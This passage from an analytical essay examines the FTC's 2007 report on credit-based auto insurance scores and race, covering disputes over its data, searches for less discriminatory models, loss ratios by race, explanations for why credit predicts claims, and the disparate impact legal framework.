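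The two sides also disagreed about whether anybody had vouched for the data. In December 2005 the FTC told Congressman Barney Frank that it could not verify the data independently, and that it had been unable to get written assurances because the insurers were reluctant to identify themselves. The majority wrote that the assurances arrived on March 30, 2007, in a letter from Richard Smith of the consulting firm Towers Perrin Tillinghast, which had bought EPIC. They added that a company that submitted false data could face criminal charges. Harbour cited the same letter as confirmation that the insurers themselves had never verified anything in writing. The letter came from a consultant, not an insurer, less than four months before the report, when most of the analysis must have been finished.

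The companies are unlikely to have rigged the data to hide racial differences, because they held no race records and drew the samples in the second half of 2002, before Congress ordered the study in December 2003. But the choice of companies may have biased the data. After EPIC published its results, some of the companies in its study declined to let the FTC use their data, and a company whose scores predicted claims poorly might have preferred to stay out. The majority pointed to the CLUE records as an independent check, and those records showed the same relationship between scores and claims. However, the FTC looked up the same policyholders in CLUE, so the check could catch misreported claims but not an unrepresentative choice of customers or companies.

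Texas provides a better check. Its insurance department had used compulsory powers, and it also found that low scorers had more claims and that Black and Hispanic customers had lower scores. Harbour cited the Texas data as a model for the FTC, and the majority replied that the two studies agreed on the key issues. The studies did agree on those two findings, but the Texas reports cannot be used to confirm the FTC's figure for the proxy effect.

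Harbour also objected that the sample contained too few minority and low-income customers, so the FTC had to reweight it. The majority fairly answered that no group of insurers has customers who mirror the whole country, so any sample would have needed weights. When the FTC ran the analysis without weights, scores raised predicted claims by 11.6 percent for Black customers and 5.8 percent for Hispanic customers, somewhat more than in the main results, and the proxy effect was very similar.

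Her objection about premiums is harder to dismiss. The FTC did not analyze how scores affected what companies actually charged people. The majority explained that many of the premiums from 2000 and 2001 had been set without scores. That was a good reason not to use them, but the agency could have collected newer ones. By the time it published the study, all the largest car insurers were using scores.

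### Could the true proxy effect be larger?

Harbour thought the real proxy effect might be greater than the FTC's estimate, and the report contains some support for this. When the staff identified race only from the makeup of each customer's census block, the estimated proxy effect shrank. Measurement error normally has this effect, because a model cannot fully adjust for a badly measured trait. The Social Security records were better but still relied on estimated probabilities for many people, so they probably hid some of the proxy effect too, especially for Hispanic customers.

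At least one error may instead have exaggerated the proxy effect. The FTC had no good measure of local theft risk, so its analysis may have attributed differences between neighborhoods to race in comprehensive coverage, where the proxy effect was largest.

The finding that scores predict claims mostly for reasons other than race looks solid, because only very large errors would overturn it. For race alone to make the lowest-scoring tenth of customers cost 2.03 times as much as the highest-scoring tenth for collision, Black and Hispanic customers would need more than five times the claims of other customers with the same score. The FTC estimated about 1.25 times. Even if the true figure were 1.5, the lowest tenth would still cost almost 1.8 times as much as the highest. The exact figures of 1.1 and 0.7 points are less certain, because they come from one set of companies in one year and nobody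 outside the industry chose the sample.

The phrase "reasons other than race" covers only the link between scores and racial identity as the FTC recorded it. The score may also reflect other things the models left out, such as how far people actually drive, and some of these may be distributed unequally too. The FTC considered several explanations for why credit predicts claims but did not settle on any.

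### How each side used the results

Within days of publication, both sides said that the report supported them. Insurance Journal's *FTC Finds Use of Credit Helps Consumers, Insurer Group Says* (2007) quotes PCI, a trade group for insurers, as saying that there should now be "no doubt about the value" of credit information. Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Says FTC Proves Credit Scoring Costs Minorities* (2007) reports that Consumers Union said the report confirmed that Black and Hispanic drivers paid more because of scoring. Both statements can be true, since a score can predict claims well and still raise the average price for some groups. Consumers Union's statement is a little stronger than the evidence, because the FTC had estimated claims, not prices. However, the FTC's announcement also said that scoring "likely" had this effect on prices.

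According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007), four consumer and civil rights groups rejected the report as industry propaganda and compared it to a federal study of smoking that used data selected by tobacco companies. They also said that the FTC had found scoring to be a proxy for race even in data "handpicked by the industry." This is correct only in that the proxy effect was above zero, and the FTC found in the same analysis that the effect explained a small part of the score's predictive power. The groups' claim that there was scant evidence of a meaningful connection between scores and losses was even weaker. The FTC could not explain the connection, but it found one in the insurers' data and in the separate claims records, as Texas had.

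Their complaint about emphasis has more merit. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center said the report played down its findings on race, which she considered the main question Congress had asked. The FTC's summary does state the 10 and 4.2 percent increases plainly. But its next conclusion is that scores have "little effect" as a proxy, which a reader could easily take to mean that scores have little effect on minority customers.

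The House held a hearing on the report on October 2, 2007. Mel Watt, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, had said that the report raised "serious concerns," according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers' Use of Credit Scores on Agenda on Capitol Hill Today* (2007). Commissioner Rosch defended the report at the hearing and worried that "the forest will get lost in the trees" in the arguments over method. Harbour's objection to voluntary data influenced the FTC's home insurance study. She had urged the agency to use its compulsory powers, and in May 2008, under pressure from House Democrats, it announced a plan to require data from nine home insurers, according to PropertyCasualty360's *House Challenges Insurer Use of Credit Scoring Tool* (2008). An insurers' association said it still hoped for a compromise that would avoid compulsory data collection.

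## Searching for an equally accurate score with smaller gaps

The proxy test left most of the disparity in place. Scores still raised Black customers' predicted claims by 8.9 percent after the FTC accounted for race. Insurers can defend that increase on the grounds that the scores predict losses, but this defense assumes that they need these particular scores. Suppose another model predicted claims equally well and put fewer Black and Hispanic customers in the lowest-scoring tenth. An insurer that kept the first model would then need a reason other than accuracy. The second model would be a less discriminatory alternative, which Congress had told the FTC to look for without saying how close the accuracy had to be.

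### The FTC's four models

The FTC first needed a baseline, but it could not fairly use ChoicePoint's or FICO's score, because even a crude model built on the FTC's own data would predict the claims in those data better than an outside score. So the staff used the fifteen-variable scorecard they had built without considering race from ChoicePoint's 180 variables. The scorecard's lowest-scoring tenth of customers were more than three and a half times as risky as its highest-scoring tenth for bodily injury coverage, and more than twice as risky for property damage. The scorecard also predicted claims on about 800,000 policies that the staff had not used to build it.

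The baseline's racial gaps were close to those of ChoicePoint's score and came mainly from late payments, adverse public records and high balances. For example, 44 percent of Black customers had certain delinquencies or adverse public records, compared with 15.5 percent of white customers.

For the second model, the staff added race, ethnicity and neighborhood income as controls when choosing the credit variables and setting their weights. The finished scorecard does not use a customer's race. Two of the fifteen variables changed, and both had weak effects. The weights barely changed. For example, the factor for having no recent late accounts was 1.36 in the baseline and 1.35 in the new model.

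The third model used only non-Hispanic white customers, so the credit variables could not pick up racial differences. This time eight variables changed, including the second most influential one, but the new set still covered the five usual kinds of credit information.

Both models predicted claims about as well as the baseline and spread Black and Hispanic customers across the range of scores in nearly the same way. The only noticeable change was that Asian customers scored lower on the model built from white customers' data. One reason may be that this model heavily penalized people whose accounts averaged less than 32 months old, a group that included 9.1 percent of Asian customers and 3.8 percent of white customers.

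Neither model was likely to narrow the gaps, because both were designed to remove the proxy effect, which the FTC had already found to be small. The staff designed the fourth model to narrow the gaps directly. They measured how well each credit variable predicted claims and how well it predicted whether the customer was white or a member of a minority group. They put both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracted twice the second from the first, and at each step added the variable with the highest result to the model.

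Suppose late payments rate 0.9 for predicting claims and 0.5 for predicting race, while the number of bank loans rates 0.3 and 0.05. Subtracting the race rating once gives 0.4 for late payments and 0.25 for bank loans, so late payments rank higher. Subtracting it twice gives −0.1 and 0.2, so bank loans rank higher.

The real procedure dropped every variable that directly measured delinquency. Most of the variables it chose described the number and type of a customer's accounts. One was whether the customer had an open bank installment loan, as 31.5 percent of both Black and white customers did. The gaps narrowed a lot, but so did the difference in claims between high and low scorers, for all four types of coverage.

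| Model | Variables that differ from the baseline | Prediction of claims | Racial gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | Strong | 27% of Black customers in the lowest tenth |
| Controls for race, ethnicity and income | 2 of 15 | About the same | Nearly identical |
| White customers only | 8 of 15 | About the same | Nearly identical, except that Asian customers scored lower |
| Variables discounted for group differences | 12 of 15 | Much weaker | 14% of Black customers in the lowest tenth |

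### How thorough the search was

The FTC wrote that its failure to find a better model was "by no means definitive" but did strongly suggest that no such model was readily available. The second claim is harder to accept than the first, because the staff tried very few versions of the one approach that could have worked.

According to a footnote, subtracting the race measure once instead of twice produced "much larger differences" between groups, and dividing one measure by the other gave a model much like the published one. The report does not give the accuracy of the single-subtraction model. It therefore shows that a model with no penalty has large gaps and that one with a heavy penalty predicts poorly, but it reveals little about the models in between. A model that cut the share of Black customers in the lowest tenth from 27 to 22 percent, for example, might have lost very little accuracy.

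Another limitation of the penalty was that it affected which variables entered the model, but not how much weight they received. Although late payments predict claims well, the procedure excluded them because they differ greatly by race. The staff could have kept them with a smaller weight, which might have been a better compromise.

The search covered only credit variables, although Congress had asked about "factors" with less negative impact, which could include facts about driving. The FTC's driving data were poor, with accident records missing for about 35 percent of the cars in its sample and annual mileage for about 27 percent. If credit partly reflects how much or how carefully people drive, better driving data might predict some of the same risk with a smaller racial gap. Harbour urged the FTC to compare alternative predictors of risk in its home insurance study. She complained that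 the car report spent only a few pages on alternative models, and summed up its answer as "we don't really know."

### The Federal Reserve's study of credit scores

Congress had given the other half of the assignment, a study of ordinary credit scores, to the Federal Reserve. Its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* came out in August 2007, a month after the FTC's. Federal Reserve staff had 312 credit characteristics for 232,467 people and chose 19 of those characteristics for a model that predicted serious delinquency. They used one scorecard for people with few accounts, one for people with serious problems on file, and one for everyone else. The scores ranked people from 0 to 100, and Black people scored 28.3 points lower on average than non-Hispanic whites.

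The staff dropped the characteristics from the model one at a time, then tried adding each one they had originally left out. Dropping one usually changed a group's average score by a point or less, because the remaining characteristics carried much of the same information. No addition changed the average Black score on any scorecard by more than 0.39 points. Dropping a whole category changed scores somewhat more. Without payment history, the average Black score rose by more than 5 points among people with few accounts and by about 2 points among those with serious problems on file.

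The staff also re-estimated the model's weights, first with controls for race and then using only white borrowers. In both cases the average score for Black borrowers rose by 0.1 points, and the model predicted delinquency about as well as before. Credit characteristics barely served as proxies for race in these data. Insurance trade groups cited the study in their defense, although it did not directly address insurance, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Fed finds no race bias in credit scoring* (2007). The study was also narrower than what Congress had requested, since the staff did not search for the smallest gap possible at a given level of accuracy.

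The Federal Reserve came closest to finding a less discriminatory alternative when it looked at immigrants rather than race. Recent immigrants had short US credit histories, which lowered their scores, but they repaid their debts somewhat better than those scores predicted. Among people with clean files, dropping the average age of accounts from the model cut the gap between recent immigrants and people born in the US from 14.6 points to 7.6.

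The size of the loss in accuracy depends on how one measures it. The Federal Reserve used the KS statistic, which is the largest difference, at any cutoff, between the share of bad payers and the share of good payers who score below it. Dropping characteristics related to the length of credit history from all three scorecards lowered the statistic only slightly, from 73.0 to 72.8. When the staff dropped the age of accounts, however, 46 percent of scores among people with clean files moved at least a point in the wrong direction, and only 30 percent moved that far in the right one. The Federal Reserve called the loss of accuracy significant and advised against the change. Someone who cared more about the gap could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion from the same figures.

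### Estimating with race and pricing without it

Four years later, economists Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove proxy effects without banning useful variables such as credit scores. The analyst includes race when estimating the model, so that the other variables don't absorb its effect, and then assigns everyone the average value for race when making predictions. They tested the method on data from a US program that profiles unemployed workers.

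Suppose the invented insurer from the previous section has 1,000 low scorers and 1,000 high scorers. One racial group makes up 300 of the low scorers and 50 of the high scorers, or 17.5 percent of all customers. High scorers outside the group cost the insurer $400 a year, low scorers cost $80 more, and members of the group cost $40 more than others with the same score. The analyst estimates all three numbers and adds 17.5 percent of the $40, or $7, to everyone's price. Low scorers pay $487 and high scorers pay $407, whatever their race.

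| Method | Low scorers pay | High scorers pay | Group's average price | Others' average price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave race out of the model | $492 | $402 | $479 | $440 | $39 |
| Estimate with race, price without it | $487 | $407 | $476 | $441 | $35 |
| Ban the score | $447 | $447 | $447 | $447 | $0 |

All three methods bring in the same total revenue. The second method's prices differ from the average costs of low and high scorers by $5, compared with $45 under a ban. So the method loses little accuracy but closes only one-ninth of the gap. The rest remains because the group has more low scorers, who cost more to insure whatever their race.

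Actuarial researchers later developed the idea for insurance. Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich published a method called discrimination-free pricing in 2022, and *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) describes their paper as the first to define direct and indirect discrimination mathematically. Direct discrimination means using the protected trait to set the price. Indirect discrimination means letting other variables stand in for it. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) restates the definitions, which come down to two formulas:

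price that ignores race = sum over groups of (expected cost of such a customer in that group × the group's share of *customers with the same characteristics*)

discrimination-free price = sum over groups of (expected cost of such a customer in that group × the group's share of *all customers*)

In the example, a low scorer would cost $520 in the group and $480 outside it. Because the group makes up 30 percent of low scorers, a model that ignores race gives 0.30 × $520 + 0.70 × $480 = $492. In effect, the model uses the score to estimate the customer's race. The discrimination-free price uses 17.5 percent instead of 30 percent and comes to $487, as in the table.

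The justification for this swap depends on an assumption about what causes claims, and that assumption fits race poorly. In the FTC's data, Black and Hispanic customers' higher costs for comprehensive coverage were probably due partly to local car theft. An analyst who averages out race would also remove some of that risk from the prices, although an insurer with good theft data could lawfully charge for it.

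The method is also similar to one the FTC had already tried. The FTC's second model estimated the weights with race included and then calculated scores without it, and the gaps hardly changed.

### Many models, similar accuracy

The more serious challenge to the FTC's answer comes from research on model multiplicity, the finding that many different models can predict the same outcome about equally well. Two models with the same error rate can make mistakes about different people and so produce different gaps between groups. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that the least discriminatory model is hard to find, so a company is unlikely to have found it by luck. It concludes that a model somewhat less discriminatory than the company's current one "can almost certainly be found in practice."

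The FTC's results contain an example of multiplicity. The baseline and the model built on white customers differed in eight of their fifteen variables and predicted claims about equally well, yet they produced different results for Asian customers. If an insurer had started with the second model, the baseline would have been a plausible less discriminatory alternative for Asian customers. For Black and Hispanic customers, the two models gave nearly the same results, so choosing different variables does not narrow a gap by itself, and someone has to search for models with smaller gaps.

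Software can now search for an equally accurate score with smaller gaps. A typical search trains hundreds or thousands of models with different variables, settings and penalties for group differences, discards those that predict noticeably worse than the original, and ranks the rest by the size of the gap. The FTC's fourth model was a very small search of this kind, with three versions of one type of penalty.

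In a large search, some models will look both accurate and fair in one sample by chance. Laufer and Raghavan (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, found that formal definitions of a less discriminatory model have basic problems unless the analyst compares the models on held-out data, meaning data not used to build them. They also found mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a company can search, but considered those limits weak. They concluded that no purely numerical definition is enough and that courts and companies will have to rely on some standard of what is reasonable.

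*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition of an alternative and offers a statistical test for whether one exists, which accounts for a regulator's limited sample. An alternative must be at least as accurate as the original for each of two groups, at least as fair overall, and better on at least one of these counts. Under this definition, the Federal Reserve's model without the length of credit history would not qualify if the small drop in accuracy was real. It might qualify under a standard of reasonableness.

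### Whether the FTC's answer would change

Including race when estimating the model and leaving it out when setting prices would probably not have changed the FTC's answer. The agency had tried this method, which removes only the proxy effect, and that effect was small.

A modern search probably would have found an equally accurate model with a slightly smaller gap, because there were 180 overlapping variables and the staff had chosen the baseline for accuracy alone. A large reduction seems much less likely. Late payments and high balances were among the best predictors of claims and also differed most by race, and the fourth model predicted much worse without the delinquency variables. Similarly, the Federal Reserve found that dropping one characteristic at a time barely changed the racial gap in credit scores. These are guesses about a search that the FTC did not run, and better driving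 data could allow a larger reduction.

All of these methods need data on individual customers' race, either to estimate the model or to measure the gaps. A search also needs enough minority customers to detect small improvements, and a second sample with race data to check the results. The FTC had no such second sample. Its sample already included every policy with a claim, so it checked the baseline against claims from a later period, for people whose race it had not looked up. It reported the accuracy of the two race-neutral models only for the sample it had used to develop them.

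Even a perfect sample of an insurer's customers would leave out applicants who went elsewhere, and the insurer never learns about their claims. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Insurers are best placed to run these searches because they have the models, credit data and claims, but they do not record race. Prince and Schwarcz, in the *Iowa Law Review*, suggested that lawmakers could require companies to collect and disclose data on protected traits, or to use models that isolate the predictive power of other variables. The second requirement depends on the first, because an analyst cannot separate the effects of race and credit without some information about race. Researchers have begun to look for ways around this. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) covers the case where the insurer has only a version of the sensitive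 data altered to protect customers' privacy.

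## Whether an accurate score with unequal results does harm

Even after a much better search for a fairer score, someone would still have to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The two sides never agreed on that, or on what the harm was. Insurers defined harm as charging customers more than their expected claims justify. Consumer and civil rights groups also objected to higher average prices for Black and Hispanic customers, and to prices that reflect past discrimination or bad luck. These complaints require different measurements, so an investigator can find no harm by one standard and substantial harm by another in the same data.

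| Possible harm | What an investigator has to measure |
|---|---|
| A group pays more than its claims justify | Premiums and claims, by group |
| A group pays more, whatever the reason | Premiums, by group |
| Customers pay for past discrimination or misfortune | Why scores differ, and why they predict claims |

In October 2007, Commissioner Rosch testified for the Federal Trade Commission under the title "Are They Fair?" He defended the agency's findings that scores predict risk and probably raise prices for Black and Hispanic customers, but he did not say whether the scores are fair.

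### The insurers' case

All insurance moves money from people who have no accidents to people who do. The FTC distinguished this from a subsidy, which arises when a customer pays more than the claims expected from them before anyone knows who will crash. Scores reduce these subsidies, and insurers argue that banning scores would bring them back.

In the FTC's analysis, using scores lowered predicted claim costs for about 36 percent of Black customers and 47 percent of Hispanic customers. These customers benefit because the score predicts claims within each racial group as well as between groups. Without it, they would help pay for higher-risk drivers of every race.

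Insurers also argue that the same objection would apply to many other risk factors. Most risk factors differ by race to some extent, as the Texas insurance commissioner argued in 2005, and the FTC found a proxy effect in three of the four other factors it tested. Driving records also differ by race, so if a difference between groups were enough to rule out a factor, insurers would have to charge careful and reckless drivers similar prices.

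Some of the wider benefits that supporters claimed have less evidence. In theory, people who pay the true cost of their risk make better decisions about whether to own a car, but the FTC found no data on whether scores had this effect. It also tested for adverse selection, in which customers who know they are risky buy more coverage. Low-risk drivers tended to choose higher deductibles, meaning less coverage, but the pattern remained when the analysis included scores. Either adverse selection did not cause the pattern, or scores did not correct it.

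### The critics' case

Critics reply that a score can be accurate because it reflects an earlier injustice. If discrimination in jobs, housing or lending left a family with less savings, its members are more likely to miss payments, and the insurer charges them more as a result. Leibowitz accepted that the scores predict risk but still saw "vestiges of our history of discrimination" in the racial gaps. Canadian Underwriter's *Why these four P&C rating factors may be racially biased* reports that a Casualty Actuarial Society task force later examined the history of four common pricing factors (credit scores, location, homeownership and driving records) and concluded that racially biased policies and practices may have affected all four. So the insurers' point that most factors differ by race can also support the critics, since the same history may have shaped several of those factors.

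Illness or job loss can also ruin a careful driver's credit. The FTC acknowledged that some people have low scores because of errors in their files, or because few mainstream lenders operate where they live. It also acknowledged that adding scores makes predictions better on average but worse for some people, such as safe drivers with poor credit. Insurers can fairly answer that every factor, including age and driving record, gives inaccurate predictions for some people.

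The critics' third complaint was that nobody could explain the link between credit and accidents. In 2007 the Consumer Federation of America warned that if insurers did not have to show a meaningful connection, they could price on hair color. The comparison is unfair to the evidence, because credit does predict claims and hair color would be useless to an insurer unless it did too. It works better as a question about principle. If red-haired drivers did have more claims, the insurance standard of equal prices for equal expected losses would let insurers charge them more, and many people would still think that wrong.

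Finally, drivers cannot refuse to buy insurance, a point the federation repeated in *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024), about a study of car insurance in Washington, D.C. Most states require liability coverage, which protects the driver's assets against claims by other people. The FTC noted that a driver with few assets has little to protect, so the coverage may be worth less to them than it costs. Because the law makes these drivers buy something that mainly benefits others, the public has good reason to care how the cost is shared. But this does not settle whether insurers should use credit to set premiums, because low-risk drivers have to buy insurance too.

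### Loss ratios by race

If insurers overcharge a group relative to its risk, that group's loss ratio, the share of its premiums used up by claims, should be lower than other groups'. The loss ratios by race in a footnote to the FTC's 2007 study point the other way. The District of Columbia's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) published newer figures in 2024 in *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, for which the auditing firm ORCAA inferred customers' race from their names and addresses. Its loss ratios cover 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020, each for one driver with one car.

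| Group | FTC loss ratio, 2000–2001 | D.C. loss ratio, 2019–2020 | D.C. average premium | D.C. average claims | Premium left after claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 36% | $710 | $256 | About $450 |
| Black | 80% | 60% | $1,024 | $612 | About $410 |
| Hispanic | 81% | 43% | $859 | $370 | About $490 |
| Asian (in D.C., Asian or Pacific Islander) | 67% | 38% | $735 | $280 | About $450 |

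The FTC's figures combine the four main types of coverage. Black customers' premiums would have had to be about 29 percent higher to lower their ratio to the 62 percent for white customers. The differences between groups were largest for bodily injury coverage and fairly small for property damage. For collision, the ratio was about 84 percent for Black customers, 86 percent for Hispanic customers and 63 percent for white customers.

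This is good evidence that the companies in the FTC's data did not overcharge Black and Hispanic customers as groups, compared with white customers. It is much weaker evidence about scores, because companies had set most of those premiums without them. As a rough calculation, suppose that none of the premiums reflected scores, and that insurers then changed each group's prices by exactly as much as the FTC's models predicted, such as 10 percent more for Black customers. The loss ratios would become 73 percent for Black customers, 78 for Hispanic, 70 for Asian and 63 for white, so the gap would narrow but remain. However, a company might raise low scorers' prices by more than their claims justify, and nobody could detect that from premiums from 2000 and 2001.

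The D.C. premiums come from a period when many insurers used scores, and Black drivers still had the highest loss ratio. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the industry quickly took the study as confirmation that its prices were not unfairly discriminatory. The averages fit that reading, but DISB did not collect credit scores, so its data can't show how scores affected the prices. D.C. also forbids insurers to price by neighborhood. If claims cost more in the parts of the city where more Black drivers live, that rule would hold their premiums down relative to their claims, and part of their high loss ratio would result from public policy.

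Comparing loss ratios also assumes that an insurer's other costs rise in proportion to the premium. Some do, such as agents' commissions, but sending a bill costs about the same for a $700 policy as for a $1,000 one. The last column of the table shows the dollars left after claims. Insurers kept about $40 less from the average Black driver than from the average white driver, a much smaller difference than the loss ratios suggest. They kept about $35 more from the average Hispanic driver than from the average white driver, even though Hispanic drivers had the higher loss ratio. Whether Hispanic drivers paid too much or too little compared with white drivers therefore depends on how an analyst divides up the other costs.

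A group average can also hide overcharging within the group. Black customers with low scores might pay more than their claims justify while Black customers with high scores pay less, and the overall ratio would look the same. To detect this, somebody would have to compare premiums and claims by race and score together.

Claims also don't purely measure how someone drives, because theft, potholes, poor street lighting and a willingness to file can all produce them. In DISB's data, Black drivers had more than twice as many claims as white drivers on average, and both Black and Hispanic drivers had more accidents on their records. These figures are hard to reconcile with DISB's statement that there was no evidence that Black and Hispanic drivers were riskier at the wheel. A safer conclusion is that the data could not separate driving from the other causes of claims.

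DISB now plans to look for the reasons, using claims from 2022 to 2024 at the ten largest insurers. DISB's *Unintentional Bias Claims Analysis* lists the planned comparisons, including the time of day, whether a lawyer was involved, and the lighting and condition of local roads. The plan describes Black drivers' losses as 2.38 times white drivers' losses after adjusting for factors such as age and driving record. This appears to be a mistake, because 2.38 is the unadjusted ratio of $612 to $256 in the original report. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) found a more serious problem in the draft request, which it understood to cover only policies with claims. Without data on policies that had no claims, DISB could not calculate how often each group files one.

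### Uninsured drivers

A price can match a driver's risk and still be more than the driver can pay. If scores push some low scorers out of insurance, their premiums and claims disappear from the loss ratios. Scores might also draw in some high scorers by lowering their prices, but the FTC thought these people were probably less likely to drive uninsured anyway.

Driving without insurance is illegal in most states, so the agency had no reliable count of uninsured drivers. Instead, it used claims on uninsured motorist coverage, which pays customers injured by uninsured drivers. It compared the number of these claims with the number of ordinary liability claims from 1996 to 2003, in states that allowed scores and in four that did not (California, Hawaii, Massachusetts and New Jersey).

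Uninsured motorist claims rose relative to bodily injury claims in the states that allowed scores and fell slightly in the other four. Relative to property damage claims, they hardly changed in the first group and fell somewhat in the second. We would expect both results if scores led more people, or riskier people, to drive uninsured.

The timing makes this explanation doubtful. The two groups of states diverged between 1997 and 2000, when most premiums probably did not yet reflect scores. With only four states in the comparison group, a change in one large state's insurance market could also have produced the result. The FTC urged caution, and the evidence is best treated as a reason to do a better study. Whether scoring leaves more drivers uninsured also matters to people with high scores, because more uninsured drivers would make everyone's uninsured motorist coverage more expensive and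 cancel some of the savings from a good score.

### Why credit might predict accidents

The FTC collected several explanations for the link between credit and claims. The one most favorable to insurers is that people careful enough to pay their bills on time may also drive cautiously and look after their cars. Brockett and Golden (2007) extended this idea to biology in *Biological and Psychobehavioral Correlates of Credit Scores and Automobile Insurance Losses*. They reviewed research on risky drivers and financial risk-takers and argued that the two groups share traits such as sensation seeking, a taste for intense or novel experiences. Brockett told a meeting of actuaries that the connection "is the psychological dimension," according to Claims Journal.

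The FTC pointed out that many of the studies examined only one kind of risk-taking, and that Brockett and Golden had combined results from separate groups of people. Risky drivers and people with bad credit may share a trait without being the same people. Even if the theory is right on average, it would not apply to someone whose credit collapsed because of a hospital bill.

Drivers' circumstances may also explain the link between scores and claims. Money trouble may cause stress and make drivers less attentive. Households with low scores may share each car among more drivers and so put more miles on it, which insurers find hard to measure. The FTC could test only the idea that low scorers spend less on maintenance, which should matter least for new cars. For the oldest cars, the lowest-scoring tenth of customers cost 1.81 times as much in property damage claims as the highest-scoring tenth.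 The ratio was 1.68 for the newest cars and 1.64 for those in between. Maintenance may explain a little of the link, but clearly not most of it.

Low scorers might also be more willing to file small claims, as Wu and Birnbaum argued after the Texas study. The FTC's results suggest this isn't the main explanation, because low scorers' claims were not smaller on average and the link between scores and claims was strongest for bodily injury liability, where the other driver usually files. Willingness to file could still play some part in collision and comprehensive claims.

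Research since 2007 has added less than its volume suggests. *Empirical Evidence on the Use of Credit Scoring for Predicting Insurance Losses* (Golden, Brockett and colleagues, 2016) confirmed that credit scores add information to the usual factors, and offered sensation seeking and poor self-control as a partial explanation. It also cited a 1949 study in which drivers with bad credit had repeated crashes at six times the rate of others. But it used the same Texas policies as the university's 2003 report, and its discussion of psychology is theoretical, with no personality tests of the policyholders. Nobody can reexamine the data, because the contract with the insurers required the researchers to destroy them.

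More direct evidence may exist in insurers' records of how people drive. *Insurers say data shows low credit scores predict risky driver behaviors* describes a white paper by the trade group APCIA. According to DISB, one of the group's executives told Congress in November 2023 that it had studies connecting credit scores with hard braking and hard acceleration. If the finding holds up, the score reflects something about driving, and the link cannot come only from differences in who files claims. But the finding would also weaken the case for using credit, because an insurer that can measure braking can base prices on it directly. DISB said it would accept hard braking as a reason for higher prices. It wanted insurers that use a proxy for braking to weigh how well the proxy predicts claims against its correlation with race. Braking data may have a similar problem, since heavy traffic and bad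 roads also make people brake.

### Judging credit data by blame

State legislators had to act without an agreed explanation. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied their resistance to insurance scores in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019). She wanted to know when people reject the assumption, which companies tend to make, that data are fair to use if they predict well. According to a summary on the sociology website The Society Pages, policymakers objected because the results conflicted with their ideas of good and bad behavior, not because the scores were mysterious or confusing. They were uneasy about charging more to someone who had done nothing wrong.

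This explains why many of them chose to exempt people whose credit had suffered from "extraordinary life circumstances," such as the death of a spouse or child. The 2005 Texas hearing, where legislators kept asking witnesses when their troubles had occurred, fits the same pattern.

Whether exempting customers after an event such as a spouse's death makes prices more accurate depends on why late bills predict accidents, which nobody has established. If late bills are a sign of carelessness, a widow's late bills reveal very little about her driving, and exempting her improves the prediction. If money trouble distracts drivers, she may be a higher risk, and other customers pay for her exemption. The exemption also does little about racial differences in scores, because a family that never had savings or a mainstream lender nearby has no single event to report.

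The public seems to reason in a similar way. Golden and colleagues cite a 1991 Gallup survey that asked 1,000 people whether drivers should pay according to their risk. The average answer was 3.36 on a scale where 4 meant strong agreement. In a later national survey, Kiviat, in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate*, asked people how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use information ranging from credit scores to web browsing history. Respondents drew strong moral distinctions between kinds of data even when told that the data predicted claims or loan defaults. People can accept pricing by risk in general and still reject some of the evidence insurers use to measure it.

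DISB tried to turn this intuition into a rule. It would allow factors that have a "rational explanation," the state regulators' association's term for a plausible account, clear to an ordinary person, of how a factor contributes to losses. It would not require proof that the factor causes losses. DISB thought that driving records met this standard and that credit scores arguably did not. But plausible explanations for why credit predicts losses are easy to produce, and the FTC listed several. The rule would tend to favor familiar factors, whether or not anyone has tested the explanations for them.

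### What more data could settle

Better data could resolve some of the dispute. Recent data linking individual customers' race, premiums, scores and claims would show whether insurers raise prices for low scorers by more than those customers' claims justify. Mileage and braking records would show how much of the score's predictive power comes from its link to driving habits.

In the invented insurer from the previous section, banning the score saves each of the 1,000 low scorers $45 a year and costs each of the 1,000 high scorers the same. The minority group's average price falls by $32, and everyone else's rises by $7. But 700 of the 1,000 people who save money are outside the group, and 50 members of the group pay more. An analyst can calculate these effects exactly but not whether the ban is fair, which depends on whether a careful customer should pay $45 more to narrow a gap they did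 not cause.

To avoid part of this choice, DISB proposed considering direct subsidies or refundable tax credits to offset the effects of wealth on premiums. Insurers could then keep matching prices to risk, and taxpayers would bear the cost instead of other drivers.

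## What lawsuits brought to light

Whether an accurate score with unequal results does harm is also a legal question. Courts can order an insurer to hand over its model and data, a power the FTC barely used in its car insurance study. Two lawsuits over credit scoring, one against Allstate and one against Farmers, show how useful that power was in practice.

### How a disparate impact case works

Detlefsen (2005), in *"Disparate Impact" Theory Provides No Support for Banning Credit Scoring in Insurance*, traces disparate impact theory to a 1971 Supreme Court decision. Customers who use it against insurers rely on the Fair Housing Act, which bans racial discrimination in selling or renting homes and in related services. Several federal appeals courts have held that home insurance is one of those services. Car insurance is not, so drivers must rely on the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which requires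 proof of intentional discrimination in the federal circuit that includes Texas. The theory therefore applies to home insurance, while most of the published measurements of scores and race concern car insurance.

The trial judge in the Allstate case, Biery (2007), in *Dehoyos v. Allstate Corp*, described three steps.

| Step | Who must prove it | What it takes in a scoring case |
|---|---|---|
| The practice causes a substantial disparity | Customers | Prices or scores by race, which insurers do not record |
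| The practice serves a business necessity | Insurer | Evidence that scores predict losses |
| An equally effective alternative has a smaller disparity, and the insurer refused to adopt it | Customers | A rival model, tested on the insurer's credit and claims data |

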